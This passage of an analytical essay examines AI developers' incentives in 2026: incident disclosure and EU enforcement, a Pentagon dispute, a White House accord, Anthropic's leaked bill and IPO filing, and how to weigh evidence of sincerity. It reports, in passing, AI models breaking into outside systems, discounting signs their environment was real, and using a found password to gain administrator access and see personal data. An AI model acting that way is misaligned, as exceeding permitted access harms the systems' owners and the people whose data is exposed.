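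Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) called its models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. The California law might not have required Anthropic to disclose any of this, since a loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident under it only if someone dies or is injured.

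In Europe, the disclosures led regulators to ask more questions. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among more than 30 recipients, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient and demanded more.

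*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

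The Commission may not have the power to punish the break-ins. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap because the model that attacked Hugging Face was still in internal testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt this. If they are right, developers have fewer legal duties for their most experimental models, which they understand least.

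A company that cares only about money will stay silent about an incident if it expects silence to cost less than reporting. Suppose it would pay $100 million in fines and legal costs if it reported the incident, and $300 million if a regulator uncovered it later. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs $60 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. Reporting becomes cheaper if the chance of discovery rises above one in three, or if the regulator cuts the cost of reporting to less than $60 million.

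Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, which can help it discover violations. A regulator can also make it less risky for people to report their own violations. In American aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, because the authorities value the information more than the fine. The AI Act has no such guarantee, although the Commission must take commitments under the code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

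It is too early to say that Europe is punishing companies for disclosing incidents. It is reportedly pursuing two companies that disclosed theirs publicly, but those incidents may have been more serious than Meta's and Google's or affected more Europeans. Not every disclosure was a free choice, either, since the victim of a break-in can also make it public. Disclosures can also be incomplete. Huxiu says that experts who examined the Hugging Face case found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. If the Commission fines a company for carelessness but treats it more leniently because it reported the incident, other companies will still have a reason to report theirs.

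The AI Office also needs ways to check what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, complains that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to verify those declarations, for example by checking test results.

### What other companies learn from the Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping to a limit the company had announced. One court has since blocked most of the government's measures, but another has upheld one of the blacklistings. A company that refuses a government therefore can't count on the courts to protect it.

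In the earlier example of a $200 million surveillance contract, a sincere company came out $70 million ahead by refusing, because it gained trust and avoided a harm it cared about. Suppose the company also sees a 10% chance that the government will retaliate and cost it $1 billion. Refusing then leaves it $30 million worse off than accepting, so it signs. A company with stronger convictions would still refuse. Refusals therefore become rarer, and outsiders learn more about a company when it refuses but less when it accepts.

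Companies can also learn to avoid the confrontation. OpenAI, for example, accepted the Pentagon's general rule and then negotiated specific limits. Others can keep their usage policies so general that officials have no specific clause to object to. Consumer and securities laws already give companies a reason to be vague, and fear of retaliation adds another. Vague policies would leave the public with fewer specific commitments to hold companies to, even if managers' values hadn't changed.

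### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's blacklisting. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", and it leaves room for later legislation. It calls for internal controls, a monitoring team, independent audits and oversight by each company's board.

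Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

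| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| **December 31, 2026** | Hire an outside auditor |
| **December 31, 2026** | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| **January 31, 2027** | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

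The controls are partly a response to the summer's break-ins. The White House says they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Outsiders will easily be able to check whether companies meet some of the deadlines, such as naming an auditor by New Year's Eve. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company sets its own minimum standards.

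The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Under the American accord, companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

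Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones. Earlier economists had regarded them as a cheap substitute for clumsy regulation. The accord may fit Lyon's description, though this administration says it prefers cooperation anyway.

Signing reveals little about a company's motives. The promises do not require much, and refusing could have offended a government that had recently blacklisted one developer and shut off two of its models in June. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force. The accord could still matter if its auditors publish unwelcome findings or if Congress turns its terms into law.

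### The leaked bill and the charge of capture

Anthropic has also tried to influence that law. On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove before release, when the company holds much of the evidence.

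The bill would also have overridden some state laws. A single national rule can save companies the expense of complying with fifty different ones, but it lowers the overall standard if it is weaker than the state rules it replaces. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Early bills often contain badly drafted clauses, so the revised wording will be better evidence of what the company wants than the leak or the company's explanation.

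Six weeks later Amodei published an outline for legislation on the most advanced AI. It included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block risky training. It also included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before new models are used in research, longer than the one Anthropic is trying out. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

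Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company can do this by supporting rules that its competitors can less easily afford, which Innes and Sam (2008) list as a possible motive for companies' voluntary environmental measures. For example, an outside audit that costs $20 million would take 0.04% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, but 20% if it is $100 million.

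Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025. Amodei replied then that Anthropic had supported an exemption in SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. The exemption is the stronger point because it removes most of the burden from small competitors, whereas a start-up that buys Claude isn't the kind that would compete with it. In the November essay, Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

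The waiting period also doesn't fit the accusation well, because it would first constrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But an established developer could benefit if the same law required every newcomer near the frontier to accept permanent evaluators and costly tests. Anthropic's largest rivals don't seem to see the general idea as an attack. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, though all three run or own large developers that such rules might protect.

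The advocates' complaint and Sacks's could both be right, because a law could be too weak to prevent a catastrophe and still expensive enough to keep out new competitors. One could judge whether Anthropic is seeking such a law by looking at whether its revised bill exempts small developers and whether the company would still support the bill if Congress removed the clause that overrides state laws.

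## Telling principle from commercial interest

Anthropic circulated a draft bill that safety advocates considered weak, and six weeks after it leaked, Amodei proposed much stricter rules. Other leading developers have similarly mixed records. To judge such a company, an observer has to combine conflicting evidence from its actions. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, describes how to do this.

### Combining the evidence

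Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be sincere about safety as insincere. The company then refuses a contract that 80% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones would refuse. With equal numbers of each kind, four sincere companies would refuse for every insincere one, so the observer should now think this company is 80% likely to be sincere.

If refusing is also profitable, more companies of both kinds will refuse. Suppose there are 100 companies of each kind, and 90 sincere and 70 insincere ones refuse. Seeing a company refuse then raises belief in its sincerity only to about 56%. The separation condition described earlier covers only the extreme case in which no insincere company refuses, while Bayes' rule also covers the more common case in which some do.

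The rule is easiest to apply to a series of acts if the observer thinks in odds:

**odds after the act = odds before it × (share of sincere companies that would do it ÷ share of insincere companies that would do it)**

The first refusal multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 4, while the profitable one multiplies them by only about 1.3. Conduct that is equally likely from sincere and insincere companies doesn't change the odds, and bad conduct lowers them. For example, if 30% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would drop an inconvenient pledge, dropping it halves the odds. An observer who started at even odds, then saw the first refusal and the dropped pledge, should now put the odds of sincerity at 2 to 1, or 67%.

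A long list of good deeds can therefore impress people more than it should. It would take six profitable refusals to raise belief in the company's sincerity above 80%, even if each were independent evidence. If the company refuses all six contracts because its brand depends on looking careful, the last five add very little evidence to the first.

It also matters who made the list. A large company makes hundreds of important decisions a year, so even an insincere company could find nine that look noble, and a hostile critic could find nine that look bad at a sincere company.

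### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine examples of conduct that he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's image. Amodei replied at length with his own list of nine choices that he said had cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes both lists.

Four of Calvin's examples concerned growth. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two more examples, the rewrite that dropped the pledge to pause and the separate compliance framework for California, concerned the company's rules. By Calvin's account, the California framework contains nothing binding about models that only Anthropic uses.

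The last three examples concerned what Anthropic told other people. In a letter to Congress, it attributed Claude's break-ins to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim it later walked back. After the White House Accord, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The ninth was the leaked bill, which Mowshowitz thought would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no law at all.

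Amodei considered the growth items ordinary business and said they came before the call to pace AI development. He defended the two rule changes as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better and took responsibility for them, though he doesn't think a company should try to avoid every mistake.

The table shows what Anthropic gave up and gained through seven of the nine choices on Amodei's list. Anthropic gave up relatively little for the other two, a policy essay and the company's detailed safety reports.

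| Choice | What Anthropic gave up or risked | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 | Goodwill among politicians who opposed AI regulation | A law close to its existing policy |
| Strict filters on biology requests | Some legitimate scientific customers, and the cost of the filters | Less risk of blame for an attack |
| Restricting Mythos | Early sales, probably postponed more than lost | Publicity and contact with large software buyers |
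| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | An agreement worth up to $200 million, and perhaps billions more | Many new Claude users |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Good relations with Nvidia, which makes the chips | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Not selling to companies based in China | Their business, which Amodei put at several hundred million dollars in February | Fewer chances for rivals to copy Claude |
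| Pledging at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $48 billion at its valuation in May 2026 | Good publicity before the share sale |

The Pentagon refusal is the best evidence of principle among the seven cases, because Amodei refused after hearing the threats and couldn't have known that so many people would install Claude.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence. Amodei says that supporting the bill was politically dangerous at the time and that the company had argued for a stronger one. But Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic had opposed a much stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the legislature amended SB 1047, however, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that thought SB 1047 was badly designed would have behaved this way, and so would one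 that wanted a weak law to avoid a strong one.

Commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's support for export controls. The controls would hold back Chinese rivals of both Anthropic and OpenAI, giving the two companies much the same commercial motive, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. Anthropic also took a risk when Amodei quarreled publicly over the controls with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, counts Huang among the two or three people who can directly affect Anthropic's supply of computing power.

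The stock pledge is by far the largest sum in the table, but it is evidence of generosity more than of caution, since a company could give away a lot of money and still test its models badly. The biology filters bear directly on safety, but any developer would want some protection against helping a terrorist. They are evidence of principle only to the extent that they are stricter than a self-interested company would make them, which is hard to judge from outside. Amodei says Anthropic built the filters after worrying results in trials of how much models help people with dangerous biology, and that the company has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons.

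Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's choices came at substantial cost and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see. If so, those choices deserve less weight as evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company in the same position would have done the same.

Calvin's growth items also reveal little about motives. Anthropic believes it has to be among the leaders to influence the industry, so it would buy chips whether or not it was sincere. Amodei's point about timing is less convincing. Anthropic filed its prospectus after he had called for a slowdown, and by Mowshowitz's reading, its business plan still centered on AI that improves itself. The company warned that it would lose to its rivals without such AI.

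Each of the three conceded mistakes favored Anthropic. The letter made the break-ins look less alarming, the comment justified staying in front, and the bill would have made it hard for the government to block a model. If these were only slips, one would expect others that hurt the company. Calvin's list can't settle this, because he was looking for conduct that made Anthropic look bad. Some of the errors on it did hurt the company, such as Fable 5's filters blocking many harmless requests from paying customers. A fairer test would be to collect every public statement Anthropic corrected in a year and count how many had originally been too flattering.

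### The same test for OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have also made choices that put them at some disadvantage. For each company, the table lists two of these alongside two that served its interests.

| Company and date | Act | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, March 2024 | Announced a tool that imitates a voice from a 15-second recording, but did not release it widely | Left the market to start-ups that already sold voice cloning |
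| **OpenAI**, August 2026 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face break-in | Delayed a future model |
| **OpenAI**, April 2025 | Removed persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks | Left one less risk that could delay a release |
| **OpenAI**, June 2026 | Proposed that elected governments should decide the pace of AI development | Implied no duty to slow down alone |
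| **Google**, October 2018 | Dropped out of bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract | Gave up a chance at as much as $10 billion over ten years |
| **Google**, December 2018 | Declined to sell general-purpose facial recognition | Left those customers to competitors such as Amazon |
| **Google**, March 2025 | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, the document describing its tests | Got its best model to users sooner |
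| **Google**, May 2026 | Agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks | Won military business |

Google gave two reasons for leaving the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. It couldn't be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and it lacked some of the required government certifications. The missing certifications make the sacrifice look smaller, because Google might not have won without them. Google also said it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had let several suppliers share it. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the replacement contract among four companies, including Google. Google's participation is consistent with its earlier statement, but it doesn't show which of the two reasons mattered more.

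The decision on facial recognition is clearer. Google had the necessary technology, and Amazon was already selling such a service to police. Still, an insincere company might have made the same decision for fear of bad publicity, especially in a year when thousands of Google's employees had protested against its military work.

By 2026, both the competition and what the government wanted had changed. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) lists Google and OpenAI among eight companies whose agreements the Pentagon announced on May 1. The agreements cover "lawful operational use", much the same general standard that Anthropic rejected in February. Anyone judging Google today should therefore give more weight to its recent choices than to those it made in 2018.

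OpenAI's decision to hold back its voice tool is modest evidence of caution. Voice cloning was a small business compared with ChatGPT, and 2024 was an election year, when a faked recording of a candidate could have caused a scandal. The announcement also advertised the tool. According to Fudan University, Altman has since called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing", but a skeptic could have said the same of OpenAI's announcement.

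OpenAI's June proposal to leave the question to Congress has a respectable argument behind it, since the public doesn't elect the managers of AI companies. But a company that wanted to keep going as fast as possible would also be happy to leave the question to a Congress that had not acted. The proposal would have been better evidence of principle if OpenAI had said what it would do in the meantime.

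### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have a financial reason to ask what a company's principles will cost. Anthropic had to answer that question in the registration document it filed on October 26, 2026.

Anthropic explains on the cover pages that a public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors therefore know from the start that managers may turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was far more than the company's advisers thought it was worth. Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had considered Musk the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could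 have weighed factors besides the price.

The duty lets managers sacrifice profit but rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed company can sue if its directors fail to balance the three interests. People affected by the company's conduct can't sue on that ground, although the duty is partly for their benefit.

The trust of disinterested outsiders has the right to elect a majority of the board, but it has less control than that suggests. It directly elects three of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis warns that the trust can't direct everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the directors.

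Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's description of its risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic states that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company also warns, Nolan reports, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that such a long document covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus for the public.

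These warnings have legal force, but they don't oblige Anthropic to be careful. American law makes a company liable if it sells shares without disclosing an important risk, but almost never punishes one for warning of something that doesn't happen. A developer that would delay a model for safety and one that never would can both warn investors that safety measures "may delay our products", and neither breaks a promise if no delay comes.

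Such a warning can still make a promise easier to keep, though it adds no penalty for breaking the promise. Shareholders who bought after reading the warning will find it harder to claim that Anthropic misled them if the company later gives up revenue.

The State of AI, a news site, takes the warnings more seriously. It argues that talk of existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped it stand out, but that the company is legally liable for such statements in a prospectus. This liability is a good reason to believe Anthropic's descriptions of past events. Mills cites one in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and saw someone's personal information. If Anthropic had invented or minimized that incident, investors could sue. The argument is weaker for predictions, because liability encourages a company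 to list every danger its lawyers can think of, including ones its managers doubt.

### How listing changes the pressure

Anthropic's largest new source of pressure may be its computing bills. Mills reports that the company has committed about $750 billion to computing, that some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. But customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Unlike a start-up that rents few chips and can go a while without sales, a company with fixed payments this large needs a steady supply of models that people want to buy, even if no shareholder complains.

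Quarterly results will also make the cost of safety measures more visible. Mowshowitz reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was considered disappointing. He lists the long retention of Fable 5 users' data among the likely causes, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor. If investors blame a safety measure for a weak quarter, managers will have a new reason to drop it. But outsiders will also have better figures for judging how much a company gives up for safety.

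In other respects, listing could relieve pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that a public company can raise money from many investors, so Anthropic will rely less on large partners such as Google and Amazon. The founders' votes protect them from removal by impatient shareholders. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out much more information, which might do as much good as the company's unusual structure.

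Share prices reflect what investors expect rather than what managers want, but they can help an observer judge whether a safety measure is a sacrifice. If Anthropic's shares rise when it announces a measure, as they did after the training delay, investors seem to think the measure will cost the company little or even make it money. That makes the measure weaker evidence of principle, because an insincere company would be more willing to take the same step. A fall in the price would suggest a real sacrifice.

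### Whether safety is a brand

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *There are no heroes in commercial AI* that Amodei is much like Altman. He regards apocalyptic talk as a kind of hype, a way of asking for more money because the technology is so frightening. He argues that someone who truly thought AI might destroy society would work on preventing the harm instead of racing to build the technology. Marcus also criticizes Anthropic for abandoning its pledge to pause. But he calls Amodei's stand on surveillance and autonomous weapons courageous, and would choose him over Altman if he had to.

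The Center for AI Safety made a similar argument when it signed the "MisAnthropic Statement" on November 18, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's safety branding with what the center calls a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself.

The Fudan analysis focuses on money and timing. It describes safety as the main distinction of Anthropic's brand and an important source of its high valuation. On June 1, 2026, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus. On June 4 it called for leading developers to slow down or pause together, and on June 9 it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The analysis adds that Anthropic was vague about how much it would slow its own work, and that its evidence of danger also showed investors how advanced its models were.

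The dates suggest that Anthropic times its warnings around financial events, but it publishes warnings so often that almost any such event will fall close to one. It had also warned of similar dangers for years before it had shares to sell to the public. Someone could test the theory by checking whether its warnings become more frequent before it raises money. Critics such as the Center for AI Safety also choose when to publish, and the Center's timing doesn't make its argument wrong.

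Amodei argues that profit and principle can support each other. In his reply to Calvin, he wrote that the "race to the top" works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier. On this view, commercial success is how Anthropic gets rivals and governments to pay attention to its safety practices. This would explain why a sincere company races, which answers Marcus's main objection. But an insincere company would race too, so racing isn't evidence of sincerity.

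Dubach points out that the theory is hard to disprove, since government pressure could also explain why rivals adopted safety frameworks. He suggests comparing how fast dangerous capabilities and safety practices spread through the industry, and thought in May that capabilities were spreading faster. He expects safety to become a handicap for Anthropic rather than a lasting advantage, leaving it with fewer possible customers and slower products. So far, any handicap has been small compared with the company's sales growth. Its valuation rose about two and a half times between February and May 2026.

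Dubach still credits Amodei with sincerity, mostly because Amodei declined both the top job at OpenAI and a merger with Anthropic, which OpenAI's board offered him after firing Altman in November 2023. Dubach thinks no other signal of credibility would have required Amodei to give up more. The prize was certainly large, but taking the job would have meant leaving a company he had founded and partly owned for one whose staff were threatening to leave, so an ambitious person with no interest in safety might have declined too.

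A customer or regulator needs to know whether a company would behave the same way if its incentives changed, and may not need to settle whether its motives are principled or commercial. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that company A is sincere, but nobody can inspect it. Suppose also that if breaking a promise became very profitable, 70% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones in A's position would still keep it. There is then a 58% chance that A would. The observer is only 56% sure that company B is sincere, but B has outside evaluators and would face a heavy fine for breaking the promise. If 90% of sincere companies and 70% of insincere ones would keep the promise under those conditions, there is an 81% chance that B would, so the observer should rely on B.

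Some promises have already been tested by a change in incentives. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted almost seven years, until competition and politics made it inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before it would have applied, but kept its two limits on military use when much of its revenue was threatened. Anyone who judged these two Anthropic promises equally reliable would have been wrong about at least one of them.

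Motive still matters when no rule applies and nobody is checking. The letter to Congress is an example. No contract specified how Anthropic should describe the break-ins, and most readers had no way to investigate them, so the accuracy of the first version depended on the people who wrote it.
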